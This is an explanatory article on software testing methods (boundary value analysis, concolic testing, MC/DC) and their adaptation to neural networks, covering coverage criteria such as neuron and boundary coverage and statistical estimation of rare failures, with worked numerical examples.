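# Boundary-Focused and Solver-Guided Testing of Neural Networks

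## How programs are tested at their edges and branches, and what a neural network changes

Boundary-focused and solver-guided testing are two ways of choosing inputs for testing software. A boundary-focused tester picks values at the edges of the ranges that a program should handle, because programmers often make mistakes there. A solver-guided tester looks at the conditions inside the program, works out what an input must satisfy to take a path that no earlier test has taken, and gives those requirements to a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions or shows that none exist. Both methods began with ordinary programs, which people write line by line. Since 2017 researchers have also applied them to neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data. A simpler alternative is uniform random sampling, which draws test inputs with equal probability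 from the whole permitted range. It takes little computation and requires no knowledge of the program, so a more complex method is worth using only if it finds failures that random inputs miss.

### Edges of the input range

Boundary value analysis tests a program with inputs at and just beyond the edges of the ranges it should handle. *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus* (Hamburg and Roman, 2025), written for the body that certifies software testers, uses the example of a registration form that accepts login names of 6 to 15 characters. The possible lengths fall into three partitions, groups of values that the program should treat alike: 0 to 5 (too short), 6 to 15 (valid), and 16 or more (too long). The simplest version tests the smallest and largest value of each partition, which gives 0, 5, 6, 15 and 16.

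Suppose a programmer means to reject any name whose length is at most 5, but types "less than 5". The program now accepts five-character names but still handles every other length correctly. This is an off-by-one fault, which Guo, Li and Tsuchiya (2025) define in *Boundary Value Test Input Generation Using Prompt Engineering with LLMs* as a computation that uses a value one step above or below the correct one. Tests at 3, 9, 12 and 20 miss the fault, but a test at 5 exposes it. Hamburg and Roman describe ten ways of getting this comparison wrong, and tests at 5 and 6 catch eight of them. The other two, "length equals 5" and "length differs from 6", give the correct result at both values, so catching them requires tests at 4 and 7 as well.

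Even for ordinary programs, the case for testing at the edges rests more on experience than on measurement. Dobslaw, Feldt and de Oliveira Neto (2022), in *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection*, trace boundary value analysis to an informal description by Myers in 1979 and find the later evidence mixed. An early study by Hamlet and Taylor favoured random testing, but Reid then found boundary value analysis more effective on a real software project. In a later comparison, Hubner and colleagues got the best results by drawing half the tests from the edges and half from the interior.

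The technique needs partitions whose members have an order, and Hamburg and Roman warn that the syllabus version does not readily apply when behaviour depends on several inputs together. An image classifier takes thousands of inputs. The technique also needs a visible change in output at the edge. Their example is a bank that charges 1% of a trade but never less than €1. The rule changes at €100, but tests at €100.00 and €100.01 return a rounded fee of €1.00 under either rule, so the tester has to use €99.49 and €100.50 for a wrong rule to produce a wrong fee.

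### Branches, and a fault that needs one exact integer

An edge in a specification usually turns up in the code as a comparison, and a comparison splits the program into two branches, one for each outcome. Some branches are very narrow. Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen, in *DART* (2005), use a short program of this kind, which looks like this in outline:

```
h(x, y):
    if x ≠ y:
        if 2·x = x + 10:
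            crash
    return 0
```

The crash happens only when x is 10 and y is something else. If x is a 32-bit integer, a random draw has a 1 in 2³² (about 4.3 billion) chance of being 10. A tester could run random inputs for a long time without triggering the crash and wrongly conclude that the program is sound.

Symbolic execution gets there by running the program on symbols instead of values. Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques*, describe the bookkeeping. For each path the tool keeps a formula, the path constraint, that collects the conditions of the branches on that path. At every "if" it splits the run in two, adding the condition to one copy and the opposite of the condition to the other. For h this produces three paths:

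- x = y
- x ≠ y and 2x ≠ x + 10
- x ≠ y and 2x = x + 10

Only the last path contains the crash, and a constraint solver reduces its conditions to x = 10 and any value of y except 10. If the inner condition were 2x = 2x + 10, the solver would show that no input satisfies it, which sampling cannot do. Symbolic execution dates from the 1970s. According to *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025), it became practical later because of SMT solvers, which are constraint solvers that combine logic with theories such as arithmetic.

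Concolic testing alternates concrete runs with symbolic analysis. DART, an early concolic testing tool, tests h by starting from random values, which in the published example are x = 269167349 and y = 889801541. This run satisfies the program's first condition but not its second, and DART records the outcomes as x ≠ y and 2x ≠ x + 10. It then keeps the first, reverses the second, and uses the solver to find values that satisfy both. The solver returns x = 10 and leaves y unchanged. The second run uses these values and triggers the crash, which random sampling would need billions of runs to find.

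Baldoni and colleagues note that the method struggles with loops, which can multiply the number of paths exponentially, and with non-linear arithmetic, which solvers handle badly. When DART meets a product of two unknown quantities, it falls back on the actual numbers from the current run and can no longer guarantee complete coverage. Generated inputs can also take a different path from the intended one, as over 60% reportedly did for one tool in the survey. Still, symbolic execution has worked well on real software. According to the survey, it found nearly 30% of the bugs that file fuzzing (feeding a program malformed files) turned up during the development of Windows 7, and other methods had missed the bugs it found.

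Test generators can also combine a solver with boundary testing. *DSpec2Test* (2026), a test generator for programs with formal specifications in the language Dafny, sets one variable at a time to an edge of its permitted interval and lets the others take any values the specification allows, so that the boundary values do not contradict each other.

### Coverage as a stopping rule

Testers need a way to know when to stop. A coverage criterion is a rule that lists what a test suite must exercise, so testers can measure progress as the share of the list they have covered. Branch coverage lists every outcome of every decision, so each "if" must be true at least once and false at least once. Avionics standards call a nearly identical rule decision coverage.

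This is weak when a decision combines several conditions. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), written for NASA, illustrates this with the decision "A or B". The table gives the tutorial's test cases, with T for true, F for false, and the value of A first.

| Criterion | Tests | Wrong expressions that still pass |
|---|---|---|
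| Branch (decision) coverage | TF, FF | A alone |
| Condition/decision coverage | TT, FF | A alone; B alone; A and B |
| MC/DC | TF, FT, FF | none of these three |

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires the tests to show that each condition can change the decision on its own. For the decision "A or B", the tests TF (A true, B false), FT and FF do this. The outcome changes between TF and FF, which differ only in A, and between FT and FF, which differ only in B. Meeting this requirement does not guarantee that the code is correct. Code that mistakenly implements "A or B, but not both" would also pass these three tests, since only TT would reveal the difference.

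Testing every combination of a decision's n inputs takes 2ⁿ tests, while MC/DC generally needs a minimum of n + 1. Hayhurst and colleagues cite airborne software containing decisions with 36 or more conditions. If 36 conditions each have their own input, testing every combination at 100 tests a second would take nearly 22 years, while MC/DC would need a minimum of 37 tests. American and European aviation authorities expect MC/DC for level A software, the most critical class.

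The tutorial stresses that coverage is a measure, not a way of testing. Engineers derive tests from the requirements, then use coverage to see which parts of the code those tests never reached. Tests written from the code alone, merely to raise the coverage figure, do not show whether the code does what it should. For a neural network, the first step, deriving tests from requirements, is largely missing.

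### The network as a program full of ifs

A feedforward neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron multiplies the values of the previous layer by weights, adds the results to a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. A common one is ReLU, which passes positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In a classifier, the last layer gives one score for each possible label, and the network outputs the label with the highest score. Training sets the weights and biases.

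*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives a toy network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden layers of three neurons each, with every bias at zero. The first hidden layer computes the sums 4a + b, −2b and b − a. For a = 0 and b = 1, these are 1, −2 and 1, which ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 1. The second layer's weights then give 3, −2 and 8, which ReLU turns into 3, 0 and 8.

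The activation pattern is the list of which ReLU neurons are on and which are off for a given input. Here it is on, off, on in both layers. Raising a to 0.2 leaves the first layer's pattern unchanged, but the sum at the second layer's middle neuron goes from −2 to 1.4, so that neuron switches on. As long as the first layer's pattern holds, that sum is 17a − 2b, so with b at 1 the neuron switches at a = 2/17, about 0.12.

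Huang, in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, a set of lecture slides, writes such a neuron out as ordinary code, in effect this:

```
u = bias + weighted sum of the previous layer
v = 0
if u > 0:
    v = u
```

Treating each ReLU as an if-statement makes it possible to apply program-testing methods to neural networks. An activation pattern then corresponds to an execution path, and "17a − 2b is greater than zero" is a branch condition that a constraint solver can work on. The use of these methods on networks dates from 2017, when Pei, Cao, Yang and Jana presented DeepXplore, a testing tool that measures neuron coverage. Huang likens this measure to counting executed lines of code. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) also adapts MC/DC, treating each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions.

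Even the toy network has something like dead code. One neuron's sum, −2b, cannot be positive when b lies between 0 and 1, so no permitted input switches that neuron on. The network's six ReLUs allow at most 64 on/off patterns. For realistic networks, Huang gives a figure above 2 to the power of 10,000, which is too many to test them all. Like the bank's fee, a ReLU's output does not jump where it switches branches, because both branches give zero at u = 0.

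The larger change is in where the rules come from. In *On Testing Machine Learning Programs*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018) explain that programmers write the rules of ordinary software, whereas training infers them from data, so some critical behaviour has no complete specification or source code. For example, a programmer can specify that a login needs six characters, but nobody can state the pixel values at which a picture of a cat stops being one.

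### Three things called a boundary

In the login form, the step from 5 to 6 is the edge of the valid range, the point where the code branches, and the point where the answer changes. In a network, these are three different places, and the literature uses "boundary" for all of them.

In a neural network, the edge of the input range is the closest equivalent to the edges tested in ordinary programs. If each pixel runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the edges are 0 and 1, and a tester can find them from the input format without looking at the network. But an all-black image is not especially likely to be close to an input where the network's answer changes.

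A neuron's value range has edges inside the network, which the tester estimates by running the training data through it and recording each neuron's lowest and highest values. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) defines neuron boundary coverage by how many of these estimated limits the tests exceed in either direction. If the last neuron in the toy example had never exceeded 6.5 on the training data, the input a = 0, b = 1 would give it a value of 8, above its upper limit. That input is unusual for this neuron, but the network's output may still be right.

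The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a network's output switches from one answer to another. In a classifier, the top two scores are equal there. Training determines the boundary's position, and no document specifies where it should be. A misplaced boundary is a classifier's closest equivalent to an off-by-one fault, because inputs between its actual and correct positions get the wrong label.

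### What counts as a failure

The fault in program h causes a crash. A network given a bad input normally returns a label like any other, so the tester needs a test oracle, which is a way to decide whether the output on a test input is right. Ben Braiek and Khomh list the lack of an oracle as one reason faults in learning code are hard to detect. Researchers use several substitutes, which do not all measure the same thing.

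The most natural failure is a wrong label, where the network and a human judge disagree about an input. Human judgement is slow, so most work in this field relies instead on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that the network gives a wrong answer. In Huang and colleagues' definition, the network labels the original input correctly, the changed input lies within a distance d of it, and a human gives both the same label but the network does not. The distance might be the largest change to any one pixel, or the number of pixels changed. In one of their examples, changing a single pixel makes the network label a green traffic light as red.

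In practice, testers rarely ask a human for the correct label. They assume that everything within distance d of a correctly labelled image should have the same label, so a computer can check thousands of inputs on its own. All the testing approaches in the 2018 survey relate to this property, so a "failure" in that literature usually means an adversarial example.

Testers can use an output rule to find failures without labelled images. An engineer sets limits on the output, such as a maximum steering angle, that must hold for every input in some region, and any input that breaks the rule is a failure. This kind of check comes closest to a requirement in the avionics sense, but it works only where someone can write such a rule.

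When no rule or label is available, a tester can give the same input to several networks trained for the same task and compare their outputs. If the networks return different labels and only one label can be right, at least one network is wrong. The comparison does not identify which one, and it misses any mistake that all the networks share. Numerical errors, such as an overflow or a result that is not a number, are the easiest failures to recognise. They usually indicate a fault in the arithmetic or its implementation more than in what the network has learned.

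The choice of oracle affects how many failures a test reports. With the distance shortcut, the tester picks the distance d. If d is too small, the test misses real mistakes, and if it is too large, the test includes images that a person would label differently and counts the network's correct answers on them as failures.

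## When uniform random sampling misses a failure

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of its permitted inputs. One uniform random test misses the failure with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a thousand, 1,000 tests all miss the failure about 37% of the time, and 5,000 tests less than 1%. For the earlier program h, a million random tests have a 99.98% chance of missing the crash.

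The formula doesn't depend on how many inputs the program takes or how complicated it is, so for a given p, random testing works as well on a network with a million inputs as on a function with two. It needs many samples only when p is small.

### What a run of clean tests establishes

In practice the tester does not know the failure probability p, but can put an upper bound on it after n tests without a failure. The 95% confidence bound is the value of p at which n tests would have only a 5% chance of all passing. This gives (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that p is below one in a thousand.

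In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, Ray and Thakkar (2026) apply this rule to a permitted failure rate of one in a billion, which requires three billion runs without a failure. They also warn that ordinary confidence intervals assume a sample size fixed in advance. A tester who watches the results and stops when the interval looks good enough needs a somewhat wider interval.

Measuring p takes more tests than putting an upper bound on it. An estimate with a typical error of 10% requires about 100 observed failures, and so about 100/p tests. If p is one in 100,000, that is ten million tests. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calls that number prohibitive even for a single image classifier.

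Failures this rare can still matter. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per message would occur about 2,500 times a day.

### A failure in one corner

Suppose a function takes ten inputs, each between 0 and 1, and fails when their sum exceeds 9.5. This happens when the amounts by which the inputs fall short of 1 add up to less than 0.5. With two inputs, the points whose shortfalls add up to less than 0.5 form a right triangle of area 0.5²/2. With three, they form a pyramid of volume 0.5³/6, and with ten, their volume is 0.5¹⁰/10!, or about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Because the whole input space has volume 1, this is also p, the probability that a uniform random sample fails.

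Random sampling needs about 3.7 billion tests on average to find the failure, and about 11 billion for a 95% chance. A single boundary test with every input at 1 finds it.

The tester has to move all ten inputs to their upper bounds together. Setting one input to 1 and leaving the other nine at 0.5 gives a sum of 5.5. The box has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corners, and only the all-ones corner fails, since changing any input from 1 to 0 lowers the sum to 9. Testing all 1,024 corners still takes little compute.

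Corner testing loses this advantage when the failure lies away from the corners. Suppose the function instead fails when the sum of its inputs is between 5.2 and 5.3. About 4% of the box fails, so random sampling needs about 24 tests on average to find a failure. All 1,024 corner tests miss it, because the inputs at a corner always add up to a whole number.

### Edges and corners with 784 inputs

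An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If each pixel value is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, it has a 0.02 probability of being within 0.01 of either 0 or 1. The probability that at least one pixel is that close is 1 − 0.98⁷⁸⁴, so only about 1 sample in 7.6 million has no such pixel. The average sample has about 16. With ten inputs instead of 784, only 18% of samples would have at least one value that close to 0 or 1.

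Corners remain unusual, but there are 2⁷⁸⁴ of them, or about 10²³⁶, so the tester cannot try them all and has to know which one to pick. In the ten-input example, the all-ones corner is an obvious choice because the function adds up its inputs. There is no similar reason to pick that corner for a digit classifier, where it is a blank white square.

High dimensions also affect tests around a real image. In *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, Downing and Bultan (2025) searched for misclassified images within a fixed straight-line distance of correctly classified ones. Larger changes are more likely to alter the label, so they tried sampling only the surface of this ball of nearby images. But in 784 dimensions, about 86% of a ball of radius 4 lies more than 3.99 from the centre, so uniform sampling of the whole ball already picks mostly images near the surface. In two hours,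 surface sampling found 10,798 misclassified images for a small network called LeNet1, and sampling the whole ball found 10,665.

The limits on pixel values made a much larger difference. When the sampler did not enforce them, every MNIST sample contained an impossible value, and the search found no usable failures. Digit images have large black backgrounds, and a random change pushes about half of the black pixels below zero. Downing and Bultan fixed this by reversing the change to any pixel that started at a limit and moving other out-of-range values back to the limit. The sampler then did not have to reject any images.

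### When the worst input has to be at a corner

A convex function on a box always reaches its highest output at a corner. A function is convex if, between any two points, its graph never rises above the straight line that joins them. So if one coordinate of an input varies while the others stay fixed, the output at one end of that coordinate's range is at least as high as it was at the starting point. Moving to that end, then doing the same for each remaining coordinate, leads to a corner where the output is at least as high as it was at the original input.

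A single ReLU is convex, and so is a sum of ReLUs with positive weights. Trained networks also have negative weights, which can put the highest output somewhere inside the box. A small example with one input between 0 and 1 is

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

This function is 0 at both edges and rises to 0.5 in the middle. If an output above 0.4 counts as a failure, tests at both edges pass, but every input between 0.4 and 0.6 fails. Random sampling finds a failure in five tests on average.

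The peak is at x = 0.5, where the second ReLU switches on. A ReLU network is linear wherever its activation pattern stays the same, so its highest output over a box is always at a corner of one of the regions these patterns define. These corners depend on the weights, so a tester who knows only the input format cannot list them.

### Random samples from which distribution?

The failure probability p depends on the distribution from which the tester draws inputs. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) defines p in terms of the network, a score that reaches zero when the network breaks the required property, and an input model, which is the distribution of the inputs.

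Uniform pixel noise is the simplest input model, but it is a poor one for images. The average brightness of 784 independent uniform pixels is 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.01, so practically every sample looks like mid-grey static rather than a handwritten digit. These samples also have no correct label, so the tester has no oracle for judging the network's output.

Webb and colleagues instead sample around real images, limiting how far each pixel may change and using the original label as the oracle. In their tests, p fell smoothly as they reduced the permitted change, so a value of p for this kind of sampling means little unless the permitted change is also reported.

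The operating distribution describes the inputs the system receives in use. Ray and Thakkar give the example of a safety monitor that can fail only when its input is 50 or more. Small inputs are much more common, and only 0.57% of inputs reach 50, so p cannot exceed 0.57%. If every whole number from 1 to 100 were equally likely, 51% of inputs would reach 50 and the limit on p would be about 90 times higher.

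In the short position paper *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, Mangal, Nori and Orso argue that requirements for networks should refer to the input distribution. They suggest that a network might reasonably count as robust if it lacks robustness only at very unlikely inputs. This standard suits failures that happen by chance, but not an attacker who looks for bad inputs. Webb and colleagues accept that, against an attacker, the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than how common failures are.

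The operating distribution is also hard to specify. Ray and Thakkar's guarantees assume that the tester knows it exactly, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of street scenes that a car's camera will record. A claim that a method finds failures that random testing misses therefore means little unless the reader knows which random tests were run.

### Proving most inputs safe and sampling the rest

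Mangal and colleagues also propose using symbolic analysis to reduce the number of samples. They report no experiments on networks, but a method called probabilistic symbolic execution had already combined symbolic analysis with probability estimates for ordinary programs. It collects the path constraints that lead to a failure, then calculates the probability that an input satisfies them.

*Symbolic Parallel Adaptive Importance Sampling for Probabilistic Program Analysis* (Luo, Filieri and Zhou, 2020) illustrates this with an autopilot monitor that calls a supervisor when an obstacle's coordinates satisfy x² + y² ≤ 1. A solver covers this circle with small boxes. Boxes entirely inside the circle count in full and the space outside all the boxes counts as zero, so only the boxes that cross the circle's edge need sampling.

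Ray and Thakkar calculate that if a proof covers everything except a region holding a share w of the inputs, the tester can sample only that region, and the number of failure-free runs needed falls in proportion to w. For a permitted failure rate of one in a billion, a w of one in a thousand reduces the runs needed from three billion to three million, and a w of one in a million reduces them to 3,000.

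In the ten-input example, the sum cannot exceed 9.5 if any input is 0.5 or less, so a solver can rule out everything except the box in which all ten inputs exceed 0.5. This box is 1/1,024 of the input space, but failures fill only 1/10! of the box, or about 1 part in 3.6 million. Smaller boxes would fit the failing corner more closely, but the number needed grows quickly with the number of inputs. Luo and colleagues note that the performance of box-splitting methods degrades exponentially with dimension.

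Their own method uses importance sampling, which draws more often from places where failures seem likely and gives each failure less weight to compensate. A simple version for the ten-input example would draw only from the small box and count each failure as 1/1,024 of a failure. The ideal version would draw only failing inputs, but setting it up requires already knowing p. Luo and colleagues therefore approach it in steps, using a constraint solver to help.

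Ray and Thakkar's tool, DiSE, chooses at each step whether to sample or attempt a proof. On programs with rare failures concentrated in a few regions, it needed up to 100 times fewer runs than plain sampling. When the failure rate was above roughly 1%, plain sampling took less computation because DiSE also has to run the solver. On 126 programs from a public verification benchmark, DiSE did better than plain sampling on 64 and worse on 62. All of these were ordinary programs with integer inputs.

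Similar tools exist for neural networks. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) presents one that estimates, within a guaranteed margin of error, how often a property holds for binarized networks, a simplified type built on two-valued numbers. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, repeatedly tighten lower and upper bounds on the probability of an output. This cut solving times on several benchmarks from tens of minutes to tens of seconds. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) lists a less time-consuming verification step as future work.

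### Reaching a rare failure in stages

A tester can also reach rare failures without any proofs, given a score that rises as inputs get closer to failing. Webb and colleagues use multilevel splitting, which breaks one tiny probability into a series of larger ones. On the ten-input example, with the sum as the score, it would work like this:

1. Draw 10,000 uniform random inputs and keep the 10% with the highest sums. The lowest sum among them, about 6.2, becomes the cut-off.
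2. Copy these survivors at random until there are 10,000 inputs again. Move each copy around in many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes its sum below the cut-off.
3. Keep the top 10% of the new set, which gives a higher cut-off, and repeat until the cut-off reaches 9.5.

Each round reduces the probability by a factor of ten. After nine rounds, about 27% of the inputs would have sums above 9.5, and 0.1⁹ × 0.27 gives the correct probability of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The tester also ends up with a set of failing inputs. For a classifier, the score can be the highest output for any wrong label minus the output for the correct label, which is zero at the decision boundary.

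Webb and colleagues tested multilevel splitting on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network came with 500 properties that exact methods could check, and it violated 172 of them somewhere in the permitted range. Plain random sampling found no failing inputs for 8 of the 172, even with ten billion samples per property. By the 3/n rule, those eight probably had failure rates below 3 in 10 billion. Multilevel splitting found failing inputs for all 172, and a typical run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling.

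The method can still miss failures. It stops and reports zero once its running estimate drops below the tester's threshold, so a zero does not prove that the network is safe. The samples that survive the early rounds may also cluster in one high-scoring area and miss a small pocket of failures elsewhere.

The method also depends on a good score. Wang and colleagues use subset simulation, which is closely related to multilevel splitting, and learn the score from examples of normal and failing inputs. On MNIST images with small changes, their average error was 400 to 500 times lower than that of traditional subset simulation with a hand-made score. However, learning the score requires some known failures, so this approach is more useful for measuring how common a failure is than for discovering it.

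Liu and colleagues recently extended these ideas to language models. They keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model's randomly generated response is harmful. They pause generation at intervals and produce more continuations from partial responses that seem likely to become harmful. They then weight the results to correct for this extra sampling, so the estimate is right on average even if they choose the partial responses badly.

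Rare failures across many different prompts are harder to estimate. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that importance sampling gives an estimate of zero unless it finds a failing prompt. As an alternative, the paper proposes fitting a probability distribution to the model's internal activations and calculating how often that distribution would produce the bad output.

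In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared these approaches on small models for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs, and the earlier activation method tended to overestimate. Their own version, which applies multilevel splitting to activations, was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate. Both activation methods depend on how well their assumptions match the model's activations, and neither produces a failing prompt for the developer to examine.

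## The coverage criteria proposed for neural networks

Code coverage is almost useless for testing a neural network. The program that runs a network is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions, and every input goes through all of it. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that, for most of the systems they tested, a single random input executed 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. Researchers have therefore proposed measuring coverage of other things, such as neurons, ranges of values and pairs of neurons.

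In the formulas below, N is the set of neurons, T is the set of test inputs, and v(n, x) is the value of neuron n on input x. Vertical bars around a set denote its size.

### Neuron coverage and its threshold

Pei and colleagues count a neuron as covered if at least one test pushes its value above a threshold t:

NC(T) = |{n in N: v(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|

The formula in their paper has "for all x", but their algorithm marks a neuron as covered once a single input activates it. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, traces the criterion to an analogy between neurons and program statements, which makes it a counterpart of statement coverage.

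The toy network from earlier has six hidden neurons. The input a = 0.2, b = 1 gives them the values 1.8, 0 and 0.8 in the first layer and 4.4, 1.4 and 5.4 in the second. With a threshold of 0, this one test covers five of them. No permitted input activates the remaining one, so adding tests cannot increase coverage.

Raising the threshold to 2 reduces coverage from five neurons to two, and raising it to 5 leaves one. A neuron coverage figure therefore means little without its threshold. Guo and colleagues give 0.5 and 0.75 as typical settings. A threshold that one neuron easily exceeds can also be impossible for another to reach. In the toy network, the third neuron of the first layer computes b − a and never exceeds 1, while the last neuron of the second layer can reach 8. With a threshold of 2, the first of these can never be covered unless the tester rescales the values first.

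To explain why random tests miss failures, Pei and colleagues imagine a classifier that mistakes a clown for a car. One neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red, and the mistake happens only when both have high values. Neuron coverage does not require a single input to activate both. A photo of an ordinary face activates the first neuron and a photo of a red car activates the second, so these two photos cover both neurons even though neither shows a clown.

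### Ranges recorded on the training data

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, replaced the single threshold with the range of values each neuron takes on the training data, from the lowest (low) to the highest (high). Three of their criteria use these limits.

K-multisection neuron coverage divides each neuron's range into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach:

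KMNC(T) = (sections reached, added up over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

Neuron boundary coverage counts the limits that the tests go beyond:

NBC(T) = (neurons pushed above high + neurons pushed below low) / (2 × |N|)

Strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper limits:

SNAC(T) = (neurons pushed above high) / |N|

K-multisection coverage resembles testing every partition of an input range. Neuron boundary coverage resembles boundary value analysis, except that the boundaries come from data and no specification requires a neuron to stay between them.

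If a neuron's training values ran from 0 to 4 and k is 4, its sections are 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4. Three tests give the neuron the values 0.5, 3.2 and 4.6.

| Criterion | What the three tests cover | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | the neuron itself | 1 of 1 |
| K-multisection coverage, k = 4 | sections 0 to 1 and 3 to 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | the upper limit | 1 of 2 |
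| Strong neuron activation coverage | the upper limit | 1 of 1 |

The value 4.6 adds nothing to k-multisection coverage because it lies outside the range. Ma and colleagues also tried moving the limits outward by half a standard deviation and by a full one. If this neuron's standard deviation were 0.8, the upper limit would rise to 4.4 in the first case and 4.8 in the second, so 4.6 would still be above the limit in the first case but not in the second.

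They measured coverage with k set to 1,000 and 10,000. Each test puts a neuron's value in at most one section, so covering all 10,000 sections of a neuron takes at least 10,000 tests. Their ordinary test set for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, had 5,000 images, so coverage could not have exceeded 50% with k at 10,000. It reached 13.5% on one network and 22.8% on the other.

### Values before and after the ReLU

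Ma and colleagues define their limits on a neuron's output, its value after the activation function. A ReLU's output is never negative, so if the recorded minimum is zero, as in the example, no input can cross the lower limit, and the neuron's boundary coverage cannot exceed 1 of 2. If every neuron in a network had a minimum of zero, boundary coverage would be half of strong activation coverage and could not exceed 50%.

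Some neurons can still produce values below the minimum recorded in training. A ReLU that is active for every training input has a minimum above zero, and some other activation functions produce negative values. Ma and colleagues' percentages for LeNet-1, a small digit classifier with 52 neurons, imply that ordinary test images pushed 20 neurons above their recorded maximum and 25 below their recorded minimum.

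Measuring a neuron's value before the ReLU changes what the criteria count. Suppose the weighted sum in the example neuron ran from −4 to 4 during training. A test that produces a sum of −5 crosses the lower limit, although the neuron outputs zero, as it did for every negative sum in training. The four sections become −4 to −2, −2 to 0, 0 to 2 and 2 to 4. Tests with sums of −3 and −1 cover two of these sections, although the neuron passes zero to the next layer in both cases.

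In *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues use separate symbols for the values before and after the ReLU. They restate neuron boundary coverage using the value after the ReLU and only the upper limit, which makes it the same as strong activation coverage. Two papers can therefore use the term "neuron boundary coverage" for different measures. Neuron coverage does not have this ambiguity if the threshold is zero or higher, because a ReLU leaves positive values unchanged.

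### The most active neurons in each layer

Ma and colleagues' other two criteria rank the neurons in a layer against each other. Top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that have been among the k highest in their layer for at least one test:

TKNC(T) = |{n in N: n is in the top k of its layer for some x in T}| / |N|

Here k is a number of neurons and is unrelated to the sections above. Suppose k = 1 and the toy network is given two tests, one with a = 0.2 and b = 1 and the other with a = 0.5 and b = 0.1. In the first layer, the first neuron has the highest value in both tests. In the second layer, the third neuron has the highest value in the first test and the middle neuron does in the second. Three of the six neurons have therefore had the highest value in their layer at least once, so coverage is 50%.

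Top-k neuron patterns, the last of the five criteria, records the k most active neurons in each layer for every test and counts the distinct combinations across all layers. The two toy tests produce two patterns. This criterion comes closer to the clown example, because a new combination of familiar neurons raises the count. The total is not a percentage, and in a large network it is soon little use for comparing test suites because almost every input produces a new pattern. Even with k = 1, the 5,000 ImageNet images produced 4,999 patterns on each of the two networks.

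### Pairs of neurons, modelled on MC/DC

Sun and colleagues build on the version of MC/DC that treats a neuron as the decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Each requirement pairs one condition neuron with one decision neuron, and covering it takes two test inputs.

A neuron can change in two ways between the two inputs. A sign change means the neuron switches on or off. A value change means its value changes by an amount the tester considers significant, according to a rule called the value function, which might require the value to at least double, for example. The four combinations give four criteria.

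| Criterion | Condition neuron | Decision neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | switches | switches |
| Value-sign | changes value without switching | switches |
| Sign-value | switches | changes value without switching |
| Value-value | changes value without switching | changes value without switching |

In all four, no other neuron in the condition's layer may switch. Coverage is then

M(T) = (pairs that some two tests in T cover) / (all pairs)

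The toy network can show all four. Going from a = 0.1, b = 0.5 to a = 0.5, b = 0.1 changes the sums as follows:

| Layer | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9, −1, 0.4 | 2.1, −0.2, −0.4 |
| Second | 2.2, 0.7, 2.7 | 4.2, 6.3, −2.1 |

In the first layer, only the third neuron switches. The third neuron of the second layer also switches, so the two inputs give sign-sign coverage of this pair. The second layer's middle neuron stays on but its value grows ninefold, so the inputs also give sign-value coverage of the first layer's third neuron and the second layer's middle neuron.

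The earlier example of raising a from 0 to 0.2 with b at 1 gives value-sign coverage, because the second layer's middle neuron switches on and no neuron in the first layer does. For value-value coverage, Sun and colleagues compare a = 0, b = 1 with a = 0.1, b = 0.5. No neuron in the first layer switches, and the last neuron of the second layer falls from 8 to 2.7, a factor of about three. The value function determines whether that change is large enough to count. In their experiments, they required a factor of two for sign-value coverage and five for value-value coverage, so this example would not have counted. They describe both numbers as empirical choices.

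MC/DC tests condition A in "A or B" by holding B fixed. Sign-sign coverage is looser in that it fixes only whether the other neurons are on or off, not their values. In the table above, the first neuron of the first layer rises from 0.9 to 2.1 while the third switches, and the decision neuron responds to both changes.

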